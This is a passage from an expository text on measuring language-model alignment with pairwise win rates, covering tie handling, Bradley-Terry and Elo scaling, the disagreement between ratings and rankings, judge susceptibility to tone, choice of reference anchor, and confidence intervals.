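
If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

The table for the moon illusion shows the idea of the proof. The aligned model is a mixture of a model that always explains the illusion correctly (90%) and one that always gets it wrong (10%), and the reference model is a similar mixture. Prevalence-consistency splits the evaluation into the four rows of the table, with weights of 54%, 36%, 6% and 4%. Each row has one prompt and one response from each model, so preference-consistency fixes its value as $h$ of the judge's probability. The weighted sum of these values is the formula above. The proof covers any discrete distribution, including a language model's distribution over texts up to some maximum length.

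Some common measures fail these conditions. One is the share of stored pairs that a model ranks correctly, which does not account for how often the model would write either response. Zhang and Ranganath work with verdicts that always name a winner, but their conditions also reveal a problem with discarding ties. Suppose the aligned model has 45 wins, 30 losses and 25 ties on one set of 100 prompts, and 10 wins, no losses and 90 ties on another. Without ties, its win rates are 60% and 100%. Its win rate on all 200 prompts is 65%, not the average of 80%, because the set with more ties carries less weight. With ties counted as half a win, the win rates are 57.5% and 55%, and the combined rate is their average, 56.25%.

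The theorem does not determine $h$, and the choice can change which model comes out ahead. Suppose the judge prefers the aligned model with a probability of 70% on three quarters of the prompts and 2% on the rest. The ordinary win rate is 53%, which favors the aligned model. If $h$ converts each probability $p$ into log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the average is −0.34, which favors the reference model, because log-odds give more weight to near-certain losses. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, every choice of $h$ leads to the same ideal model, which always gives a response with the highest possible score. The choice can still change the ranking of models that fall short of this ideal.

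Requiring prevalence-consistency is a choice. If a model gives dangerous advice once in a thousand responses, that lowers its ordinary win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Someone mainly concerned with a model's worst responses would want a measure that gives those responses more weight. The theorem also doesn't rule out the mean difference for developers who trust their ratings, since ratings contain information that preferences do not.

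The theorem's most important limitation is that it takes the judge's preferences as given. If the judge preferred the wrong explanation of the moon illusion with a probability of 83%, the aligned model's win rate would fall from 60% to 40%, even though the responses were the same. The new figure would also meet both conditions, so correcting for the judge's mistakes requires other evidence.

### The likelihood of preferred answers

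Another way to compare a model with people's preferences is to check whether it assigns a higher probability to the answers they prefer. The model does not have to write anything, and no new verdicts are necessary. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines the agreement between a model and a set of preferences as

$$A = P\left[S(x, y^+) > S(x, y^-)\right], \qquad S(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

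where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the rejected one and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. "Reference" in Li's title means the source of the preferences, such as a group of people or a stronger model, and not an opponent. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long responses from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens.

Li tested how often eight versions of Qwen2.5 agreed with the preferences in 5,120 pairs from RewardBench. Agreement rose from 61.5% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning to 77.1% for the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. At every size, the instruction-tuned version agreed more often, though for the two smallest sizes the difference was within the margin of error. Agreement was high on code and lower on safety, refusals and deliberately tricky prompts.

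Li also measured the average difference between the two scores, which depends on how strongly the model favors a response. The 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning and the instruction-tuned model with 3 billion had almost the same agreement, 72.6% and 72.3%, but the smaller model separated the responses more clearly, with an average difference of 0.27 compared with 0.20. Li warns that a few very unlikely responses can dominate such an average.

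A model can have high agreement and still write bad responses. It might give a correct explanation a probability of 0.1% and a particular wrong one 0.01%, which counts as agreement, yet write some other wrong explanation most of the time. A win rate would reveal this because the judge would read what the model writes. Li stresses that likelihood is not the same as preference, since it also depends on how common a phrase is, on formatting and on style. Measuring agreement can help developers track how training changes a model's probabilities, but it cannot replace a comparison of responses.

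### From win rates to a league table

When several models have been compared in pairs, the Bradley-Terry model can place them all on one scale. Reward models use it to score responses, but here each language model gets a single score. Suppose model X beats model Y on 60% of prompts, and Y beats model Z on 70%. The odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for X against Y and 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, for Y against Z. Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain:

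$$1.5 \times 2.33 = 3.5, \qquad \frac{3.5}{1 + 3.5} = 77.8\%$$

X should therefore beat Z on 77.8% of prompts, even if nobody has compared the two.

Leaderboards often convert these odds to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The difference between two models' Elo scores is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so multiplying odds becomes adding points. X is 70 points above Y, and Y is 147 above Z, which puts X about 218 points above Z. In the other direction, a lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to a win rate of

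$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

Real results rarely fit a single set of scores exactly. Suppose each pair of models is compared on 100 prompts, and X beats Y on 60, Y beats Z on 70 and X beats Z on 70. The scores that make all 300 results as probable as possible predict win rates of 57% for X against Y, 67% for Y against Z and 73% for X against Z. None of these matches the observed rate, so a league table based on the scores can hide how two particular models compared directly.

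*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) applies this method to 1,795,852 contests between language models, with an early version of GPT-4 fixed at 1000 points. Ties and votes that both responses are bad count as half a win for each side. Scores from decisive votes alone had a correlation of 0.999 with the main scores, so the tie rule hardly affected the order of the models. The rule can still change the gaps between models, because the correlation stays the same if all gaps grow in proportion. In the earlier example with 25 ties, the aligned model leads by 53 Elo points if ties count as half a win and by 70 if developers discard them.

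*Before the Action* instead uses an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that predicts ties. If two models have strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, whose ratio gives the odds between them when there is no tie, the probability of a tie is

$$\frac{\theta\sqrt{s_1 s_2}}{s_1 + s_2 + \theta\sqrt{s_1 s_2}}$$

The parameter $\theta$ sets how common ties are. When $\theta = 1$, equally strong models tie on 33% of prompts, and models with odds of 9 to 1 tie on 23%. This matches Lee's finding that ties are more common between models of similar strength. But the formula does not include the prompt, so it cannot represent ties caused by easy questions.

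If every model has faced only the same reference model, the Bradley-Terry model ranks them in the same order as their win rates, but it can also estimate how they would do against each other. Huo and colleagues trained one model with ordinary PPO and another with a version that skips responses whose reward scores look unreliable. Against the starting model, their win rates were 57.3% and 62.5%, which are odds of 1.34 and 1.67. Dividing the second by the first gives odds of about 1.24, which implies that the second model would beat the first on about 55% of prompts. A direct comparison could give a different result, since judges' preferences need not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

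## When ratings and rankings name different winners

Ratings and rankings often disagree about which of two responses is better. Bansal and colleagues found in 2023 that the choice between ratings and rankings can also affect which of two aligned models looks better.

### One pipeline, two protocols

The models in the study are now old. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, is a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. It wrote five candidate responses to each of about 5,200 prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which provided most of the feedback, rated 24,600 responses from 1 to 7 and ranked 46,500 pairs. People also rated and ranked the responses in 500 of the pairs, which the team used only for analysis. Thirteen crowd workers gave the ratings and another thirteen gave the rankings, with four judging each item.

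Under the rating protocol, two responses counted as equal if they got the same rating. In the rankings, GPT-3.5-Turbo always had to pick a winner, and the team recorded "equal" if its choice changed when the order of the responses was swapped. People could choose "equal" themselves, but were told to do so sparingly.

The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings, using the squared-error loss, and another on its rankings, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, which produced two aligned models. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared each aligned model with the reference model, DaVinci-003, on 553 new prompts, once using rankings and once using ratings. A tie counted as half a win.

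### How often the verdicts match

To compare the protocols, the team turned each pair of ratings into a ranking, with the higher-rated response as the winner.

| Ratings and rankings of the same pair | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |
| Equal ratings, but the ranking names a winner | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but the ranking is "equal" | 19.4% | 17.5% |

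The verdicts therefore differed on 58% of the pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 59.4% of those judged by people. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) In most of these cases, one protocol gave a tie and the other a winner. Opposite winners were much less common, but only because ties were so frequent. When both protocols named a winner, they chose different ones 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people.

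The rating scale explains many of the ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most responses a 5 or a 6, so 57% of its pairs had equal ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that rated responses from 1 to 5. The response that GPT-4 preferred got the higher rating in 50.1% of pairs and an equal rating in 42.5%. The ratings and GPT-4's preferences gave opposite winners in only 7.4% of pairs.

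People also disagree with each other when they use the same protocol. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's ranking with the majority verdict of three others, giving half a point if only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, people's ratings and rankings had 63.1% agreement, so changing the protocol made about as much difference as changing the person. This comparison somewhat understates the protocol's effect, because the team combined three people's verdicts under each protocol, which should have removed some individual differences.

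Agreement was low in both cases, probably because the responses, which all came from the same small model, were hard to tell apart. Unrelated ratings and rankings with the same shares of ties and wins would have matched by chance on 38% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's pairs and 33% of people's. Actual agreement was only 4 and 8 percentage points higher. The responses also seem to have been closer in quality where ratings and rankings disagreed. When people's ratings and rankings favored the same response, the two responses' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 points when they favored opposite responses.

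Better critics and more varied responses reduce the mismatch. In a small test by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings and rankings disagreed on 50% of pairs. *TrustJudge* defines a mismatch in essentially the same way and reports a rate of 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, on pairs of responses from a range of models.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most of the inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for ranking models. If two responses are almost equally good, it makes little difference which one wins. This is reassuring only if verdicts on close pairs are random. If one protocol consistently favors livelier responses, for example, the small errors add up and change the win rate.

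### A reversal or a lost advantage

Bansal and colleagues also found that which model had the higher win rate depended on whether people ranked or rated the responses. When people ranked them, the rankings-based model raised the win rate from the starting model's 33.9% to 45.1%, a gain of 11.2 points, while the ratings-based model reached 39.2%, a gain of 5.3 points. When people rated them, the rankings-based model gained 4.3 points and the ratings-based model gained 5.0. The rankings-based model therefore went from leading by 5.9 points to trailing by 0.7.

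The paper describes this as each protocol favoring the model trained with it. To see whether the human verdicts support that, we need the margin of error. For a win rate measured on 553 prompts, the 95% margin is at most

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{553}} \approx 4.2 \text{ points}$$

The margin of error for the difference between two such win rates is at most 5.9 points if the verdicts are independent. The real margin is probably smaller, since ties reduce the variation and both models answered the same prompts. The 5.9-point lead under rankings is therefore probably real, though only just distinguishable from chance. The other model's 0.7-point lead under ratings could easily be chance.

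The human verdicts therefore suggest that the rankings-based model lost its advantage, but they do not show a reversal. Even the loss is uncertain, because the lead changed by 6.6 points between the protocols and the margin of error for such a change could be as large as 8.3 points. A true lead of 3 points under both protocols would be compatible with both results.

Extra ties cannot explain the change. On the 500 pairs, people's ratings tied 41% of the time and their rankings tied 31% of the time. With the same tie rates in the final comparison, a lead of 5.9 points would only shrink to about 5 points.

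The team repeated the experiment in several ways with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. In one version, it built the reward models on RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model. In another, it converted the ratings into rankings before training, so that both reward models used the same loss. In a third, it fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on the responses the reward models selected. The table shows the rankings-based model's lead in each case.

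| Experiment | Judge | Lead under rankings | Lead under ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| RoBERTa reward models | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| RoBERTa, ratings converted to rankings | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Fine-tuning on selected responses | GPT-3.5-Turbo | +1.3 | −1.0 |

The leader changed every time. With the RoBERTa reward models, the lead shifted by 9.1 points, more than the largest possible margin of error of 8.3, although this margin doesn't include differences between training runs. The version with converted ratings suggests that the verdicts, rather than the loss, caused the change, but it isn't fully independent evidence because it uses the same rankings-based model as the previous version.

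The evidence for a reversal is therefore good when GPT-3.5-Turbo is the judge. But GPT-3.5-Turbo also supplied the reward models' training data, so each reward model had learned to identify responses that GPT-3.5-Turbo favors under the same protocol. Human judges are more independent, but the reversal is unproven with them.

### Why the verdicts differ

Bansal and colleagues think that critics weight qualities differently when they score a response alone than when they choose between two. Suppose one response gets 6 for accuracy and 3 for liveliness, and another gets 4 and 6. A critic who rates each response alone might give accuracy 80% of the weight, for totals of 5.4 and 4.4. With the two side by side, the same critic might notice the contrast in style and weight both qualities equally, for totals of 4.5 and 5.0, so the second response wins.

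To find out what critics paid attention to, the team asked people to explain their verdicts on 50 pairs. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling". The question was limited to 30 words and could mention each person only once. Neither response contained a blank. The first asked which of two people was better at peeling oranges. The second told a longer story about the two sharing an orange and then revealed the answer.

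Three raters gave the first response 4, 4 and 5, and three others gave the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because it broke so many of the rules. But two of the three people who ranked the pair preferred the second response. One of them found the first "kind of boring in comparison". (The paper's abstract describes the reverse pattern, in which people rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when they compare.)

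Such examples fit the explanation but cannot establish it, because different people gave the ratings and the rankings. The raters may have been stricter about rules than the rankers. This objection does not apply to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which gave both ratings and rankings and whose two sets of judgments disagreed at a similar rate.

In another experiment, critics saw both responses together but rated each from 1 to 7 instead of picking a winner. These ratings ordered the responses differently from separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, about the same rate of disagreement as between ratings and rankings. This suggests that the disagreement comes from seeing the responses side by side rather than from picking a winner instead of giving a number. However, some of it would have occurred even between two sets of separate ratings, because one person's rating of a response differed from the average of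 three others' by about 1.1 points, enough to change the order of many close pairs.

*TrustJudge* offers a simpler explanation: whole-number scores hide small preferences that a direct comparison reveals. With a finer scale and the probability-based scoring and tie-breaking described earlier, the mismatch for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Coarse scores and unclear ties therefore seem to account for over a third of the mismatch in that test. Different weights may explain some of the rest.

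### When comparison rewards the wrong quality

A mismatch between two protocols does not show which one is right. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, investigated this by changing features of a response that should not affect the verdict. They used questions and responses from MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations, and four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. For each pair, they told another model to rewrite the judge's less preferred response in a more assertive, more complex or more flattering tone, without changing any facts or correcting any mistakes.

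After the rewrite, the judge switched its preference to the altered response in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only about 9% of cases when it rated the responses separately. The results were similar for all three tones and all four judges.

These figures measure how easily a verdict changes, not how accurate it is. People may reasonably prefer a more polite answer, and ratings would also look stable if they were insensitive to small differences. Because every rewrite changed the tone, the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from that of rewording in general.

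A second experiment avoids some of these problems because its comparisons have right answers. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules, such as using exactly three paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only whether a response followed the rules, which a program could check. When both responses followed all the rules and differed only in tone, the correct verdict was a tie. Separate ratings gave a tie in 85–93% of these cases, depending on the judge, and direct comparisons in only 2–7%.

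They then compared responses that followed all the rules with responses that broke some. Both ratings and direct comparisons usually identified the better response, especially when the worse one broke all three rules. But when the worse response was also more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if that response broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of ratings hardly changed.

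Developers could raise a model's position on a leaderboard without improving its answers, for example by making them sound more assertive. Tripathi and colleagues did this with the responses of three low-ranked models, and the models rose considerably on a leaderboard based on direct comparisons. Their positions changed less on a leaderboard based on ratings.

The experiments cover only three kinds of tone, and the one experiment with right answers tests only formatting rules. They also don't use OpenAI's models as judges, partly because those models had a strong position bias. The results are strongest for tasks where a judge can check each response against explicit requirements.

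### Winners without a clear difference

Direct comparisons can also produce a winner when a judge has only a weak preference. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of good responses to 29 tasks. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, with the responses in random order, and rated every response 50 times from 1 to 10.

On average, 13.6% of a judge's comparisons differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. For about a quarter of the tasks, the rate was above 20%. The average ratings of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose can exaggerate differences or create ones that don't exist.

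The responses may have differed in quality despite the small gaps in their ratings. Their average ratings were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for a better response to score higher. Single ratings were also unreliable, with a 95% margin of about 1.2 points either way, several times larger than the gaps. Even a 9 against an 8 from a single pair of ratings is therefore weak evidence that one response is better.

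Asking the judge repeatedly makes verdicts more stable under both protocols. In this experiment, the majority verdict from 11 comparisons matched the verdict from all 50 about 95% of the time on average. For the tasks with the least stable verdicts, the majority verdict from 15 comparisons matched only 90% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to zero reduced the share of deviating verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The study is small, and both judges come from OpenAI, so these numbers may not apply to other judges.

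### Differences that ratings miss

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs in which one response is better, so a tie is the wrong verdict. In each of its 403 conversations, a user reveals something about their needs. One response then uses this information properly and the other does not. In one conversation, a user first insists on an online college program but later agrees to a hybrid one. The good response takes the change into account, while the bad one still recommends only online programs. The benchmark keeps the two responses similar in style, completeness and factual accuracy.

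Five language models rated each response from 1 to 5 for how well it used the conversation. They rated the good response higher in 63.0% of pairs and rated both responses the same in 35.9%. When the same models compared the two responses directly, they picked the good one 89.0% of the time.

The ratings put the bad response ahead in only about 1% of pairs, while direct comparisons did so in 11%. If developers broke the ties at random, the ratings would pick the good response about 81% of the time, up from 63%. Direct comparisons picked it 89% of the time, so their lead would shrink from 26 points to about 8.

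Liu and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the higher figure, because a mistake is easier to notice when a judge sees a good response next to the bad one than when the judge checks a single response. In their main test, the models judged whether a single response used the conversation correctly, and they missed many of the errors.

The results of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* favor direct comparison more clearly. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses with known reference scores. It achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random choice with separate scores and 61.2% with direct comparisons. Both percentages look better than they otherwise would because 500 of the pairs include a deliberately unhelpful response. GPT-5 could often tell which response was better even when it had given both the same score. On 3,662 such pairs with different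 reference scores, it almost always named a winner in a direct comparison and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart.

These findings are compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues, who added a difference in tone to their pairs that the judges should have ignored. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the responses differed mainly in the quality the judges were asked about. Seeing two responses side by side makes small differences more noticeable, which improves the verdict only if the differences are relevant.

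### Choosing a protocol

Direct comparison is usually better than rating for picking the best of several responses to one prompt, because the responses are often close in quality and tied ratings don't show which is best. To limit the number of comparisons, developers can rate all the responses first and then compare only those tied for the top rating.

The human judgments collected by Bansal and colleagues slightly favor training on rankings. The model trained on rankings did better than the one trained on ratings when people ranked the responses, and about equally well when people rated them. However, the rankings cost $600 and the ratings $150, so the study does not show which is better for the same money. Another drawback of rankings is that the Bradley-Terry loss could not use "equal" verdicts, which made up 47% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's rankings.

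Ratings are better when each response has to meet a fixed standard, such as following formatting rules or giving a safe dose of a medicine, because one response can win a comparison even when both are unacceptable. Ratings are also better for testing whether two models are about equally good, if the scale is fine enough to show the differences that matter. They may be safer when developers could have adapted a model's style to the judge.

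Another advantage of ratings is that they always give a consistent order. Direct comparisons can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Tripathi and colleagues found that when an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model preferred A to B and B to C, it failed to prefer A to C in 10.8% of cases, compared with 7.6% for a 70-billion-parameter one. When models ranked three responses at once, replacing one response reversed the order of the other two in 7–17% of cases, depending on the model and on where the replaced response appeared.

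Both protocols are worth using for a final comparison with a reference model, as Yagubyan recommends. Developers who train on rankings and evaluate only with rankings cannot tell whether someone who reads one response at a time, as most users do, would also notice the improvement. If the aligned model wins direct comparisons but its ratings are no higher than the reference model's, developers should read a sample of the pairs with equal ratings. The judge may have noticed real improvements that the scale was too coarse to show, or it may have rewarded a more confident tone.

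## Which reference to compare with, and how many prompts

The choice of reference determines what a win rate can show. Comparing the aligned model with its starting model shows whether training helped. Comparing it with an older or rival model shows whether it is competitive, and comparing it with a person's work shows whether it matches an expert. The same model can do very well in one comparison and badly in another.

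### The starting model

In *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, Jansen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models of five sizes to make decisions by listing the options, weighting each criterion, scoring every option on every criterion, and recommending the option with the highest weighted total. This was supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, but the comparison works the same way. Tuned and untuned models answered the same 100 questions, and one of Google's Gemini models picked the better answer in each pair. The table shows how many pairs each tuned model won.

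| Tuned model | Untuned 0.8B | Untuned 2B | Untuned 4B | Untuned 9B | Untuned 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 98 | 71 | 26 | 31 | 12 |
| 2B | – | 87 | 66 | 62 | 35 |
| 4B | – | – | 82 | 81 | 49 |
| 9B | – | – | – | 79 | 53 |
| 27B | – | – | – | – | 61 |

At all five sizes, the tuned model beat the untuned one, so training helped. The smallest model improved the most, with 98 wins, but it was still poor. It got all the procedure's arithmetic right on only 2 of the 100 questions, and it won only 12 comparisons with the untuned 27-billion-parameter model. A high win rate over a weak starting model shows a large improvement, but the improved responses may still be bad.

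The cause of the improvement is less clear. The smaller models were trained on examples generated by a stronger model, the untuned 27-billion-parameter one, and that alone could have improved their answers, whatever the decision procedure. To measure the effect of the procedure, Jansen would have needed a different reference, such as the same small model fine-tuned on the large model's ordinary answers. Jansen also does not mention swapping the order of the answers, so position bias may have affected the counts.

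### An older or rival model

The tuned 4-billion-parameter model won 49 of 100 comparisons with an untuned model almost seven times its size. For someone deciding which of the two to run, this result is more useful than its 82 wins over the model it was tuned from. But with 100 questions, the true win rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 59%, so the result does not show that the two models are equally good.

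Leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard keep the same reference model for a long time, which makes older and newer results comparable. But once new models beat the reference on nearly every prompt, their win rates are all close to 100%, and it is hard to tell which of them is best. Replacing the reference solves this, but the new win rates are comparable with the old ones only if the leaderboard also runs some models against both references.

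### A professional's work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses experts' own work as the reference to test whether models match human experts. OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to turn their real work into test tasks. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average.

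For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, other experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with the professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Because ties count in full, two equally good competitors that tie on 10% of tasks would each score 55% rather than 50%.

The experts agreed with each other on 71% of verdicts. They may have recognized some of the models even without labels, since Grok's responses occasionally included its name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

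The average also hides large differences between tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint presentations but only 14% on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the file format may not be the cause.

Scores rose quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figures from April 2026, which again count wins and ties together: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If these figures are right, the best models usually match or beat the professional on such tasks. The tasks are easier than much real work in one respect, because the request contains all the context the model needs.

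The human reference is also becoming too weak to separate the best models. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that increasingly strong models could eventually replace it. This would spread the scores out again, but a win would no longer show that a model matches an expert.

OpenAI has since built a second version for internal use, with longer workflows from real projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra. The launch was on November 17, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the score is a win rate, what the gain means depends on the starting point. Going from 50% to 56.2% raises the odds of winning from 1 to about 1.3, while going from 90% to 96.2% raises them from 9 to about 25.

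### Which anchor gives the best ranking

Leaderboards, by contrast, aim to rank many models. Comparing every pair takes many comparisons, since 22 models form 231 pairs, so leaderboards usually compare each model only with one reference model, the anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the ranking depends on the anchor.

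The researchers used the responses of 22 models to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a newer version of the benchmark with 500 difficult requests and 250 creative writing tasks. Five open models each judged all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons in total. A Bradley-Terry model turned each judge's verdicts into a full ranking. They then made each of the 22 models the anchor in turn and ranked the models using only the comparisons with that anchor.

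They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well two rankings match. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table compares some of the anchor-based rankings with the full ranking and with a human ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two responses. The judge is DeepSeek-V3.

| Anchor | Correlation with full ranking | Correlation with human ranking |
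|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick Instruct | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 anchors | 0.901 | 0.480 |

The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor. With o3 as the anchor, 21 of the 231 pairs came out in a different order from the full ranking, compared with 5 for Gemma 3 27B Instruct, a mid-strength model. On the human measure, the gap between the best anchor and o3 was 0.257. (The paper's text gives 0.19, which does not match its full table.) o3's position is unlikely to be due to chance, because it came last on both measures with all five judges.

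The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weaker models, did badly as an anchor with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but better than average with GPT-OSS 120B. But when Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on AlpacaEval with 11 models, the worst anchor was Falcon 40B Instruct, an old and weak model. Its correlation with the full ranking was 0.600, compared with 0.964 for the best anchors.

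All the correlations with the human ranking are low. Even DeepSeek-V3's full ranking reached only 0.495, compared with 0.480 for the average anchor, though it took about ten times as many comparisons. Comparing all pairs therefore measured the judge's preferences more accurately, but did not do the same for people's preferences. Part of the discrepancy with the human ranking may come from the prompts, since Chatbot Arena's users write their own.

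Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that choosing the anchor matters about as much as choosing the judge. The full rankings of the best and worst judges differed by 0.18 in their correlation with the human ranking. Their full tables show a difference of 0.16 to 0.30 between the best and worst anchors, depending on the judge. This comparison slightly overstates the relative effect of the anchor, because the best and worst of 22 anchors tend to lie further apart than the best and worst of five judges. Without o3 as an anchor, the differences shrink to between 0.13 and 0.20, so a leaderboard can avoid much of the problem by not using the strongest model as its anchor.

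### Why a very strong anchor reveals little

If two models both lose to the anchor on a prompt, we don't learn which of them gave the better response. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt *informative* for two models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts are uninformative when o3 is the anchor.

A simple formula shows how much depends on the anchor's strength. Suppose the judge only names a winner, and two models each beat the anchor on a share $p$ of prompts, independently of each other. Their results then differ on a share

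$$2p(1-p)$$

of prompts. This is 50% if they beat the anchor half the time, but only 18% if they beat it 10% or 90% of the time. The anchor is most useful when it is about as strong as the models under comparison, and even then half the prompts reveal nothing about which of the two is better.

The judges in the experiment could also call a win or loss clear or slight. This makes more prompts informative because a slight loss differs from a clear one. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45.5% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61.1% with o3 Mini, the highest share. Differences in this share accounted for 59% of the variation in how well the anchors reproduced the full ranking.

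Developers can estimate the share before running a full evaluation. In repeated trials with ten prompts, the estimates correlated at about 0.87 or more with the shares for the whole benchmark, and the strongest and weakest models were consistently among the three worst anchors. The best anchor depends on which models are on the leaderboard. If they are all near the top, the anchor has to be a strong model too.

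Using several anchors also helps, though less than avoiding a bad one. A single anchor chosen at random had an average correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking, so extra anchors could add at most 0.08. Choosing the strongest model instead of a random one lowered the correlation by 0.10.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an anchor where possible. Three models form only three pairs, so comparing them directly takes no more verdicts than comparing each with an outside anchor. A study that proposes a new training method and a more efficient version of it can compare the new method with the usual one and the efficient version with the new method, without ranking all three. If there is a natural reference, such as the starting model, they recommend using it but not drawing conclusions about how the other models compare with each other.

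### The margin of error

Any win rate comes from a limited number of prompts, and a different set would have given a somewhat different result. For a win rate $W$ on $n$ prompts, with one verdict each and no ties, the 95% confidence interval extends about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}$$

on either side. For the rankings-based model of Bansal and colleagues, which had a win rate of about 45% on 553 prompts, the margin is 4.1 points. The model was therefore probably worse than the reference model, but possibly only slightly.

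| Prompts | Margin for a win rate near 50% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points |
| 200 | 6.9 points |
| 750 | 3.6 points |
| 2,400 | 2.0 points |
| 9,600 | 1.0 point |

Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. Adding more verdicts on the same prompts is less effective. In the GDPval experiment, each model did each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt, for 1,980 verdicts per model. The true margin is somewhere between 2.2 points, which assumes all the verdicts were independent, and 6.6 points, which assumes the nine verdicts on each task always agreed and so counted as one.

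A larger sample reduces only this random error, not any bias of the judge.

### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

Developers often have win rates for two models against the same reference and want to know whether the difference is real. Calculating a margin of error for each win rate and combining the two usually overstates the uncertainty, because both models answered the same prompts.

For example, say that model X beats the reference on 250 of 500 prompts (50%) and model Y on 225 (45%). If the two results were independent, the margin for the difference would be 6.2 points, and a lead of 5 points could easily be chance. But the results for each prompt might look like this:

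| | Y beats the reference | Y loses |
|---|---|---|
| X beats the reference | 200 | 50 |
| X loses | 25 | 225 |

On 425 prompts, the two models had the same result, perhaps because the reference model's response was very good or very bad. These prompts add uncertainty to each win rate but not to the difference. Only the other 75 affect the lead, and X did better on 50 of them. If $b$ is the share of all prompts on which only X wins and $c$ the share on which only Y wins, the margin for the difference is

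$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b$ = 10% and $c$ = 5%, this gives 3.4 points, so X's lead of 5 points is unlikely to be due to chance. To get this extra precision, developers only need to keep the verdict for each prompt, not just the totals.

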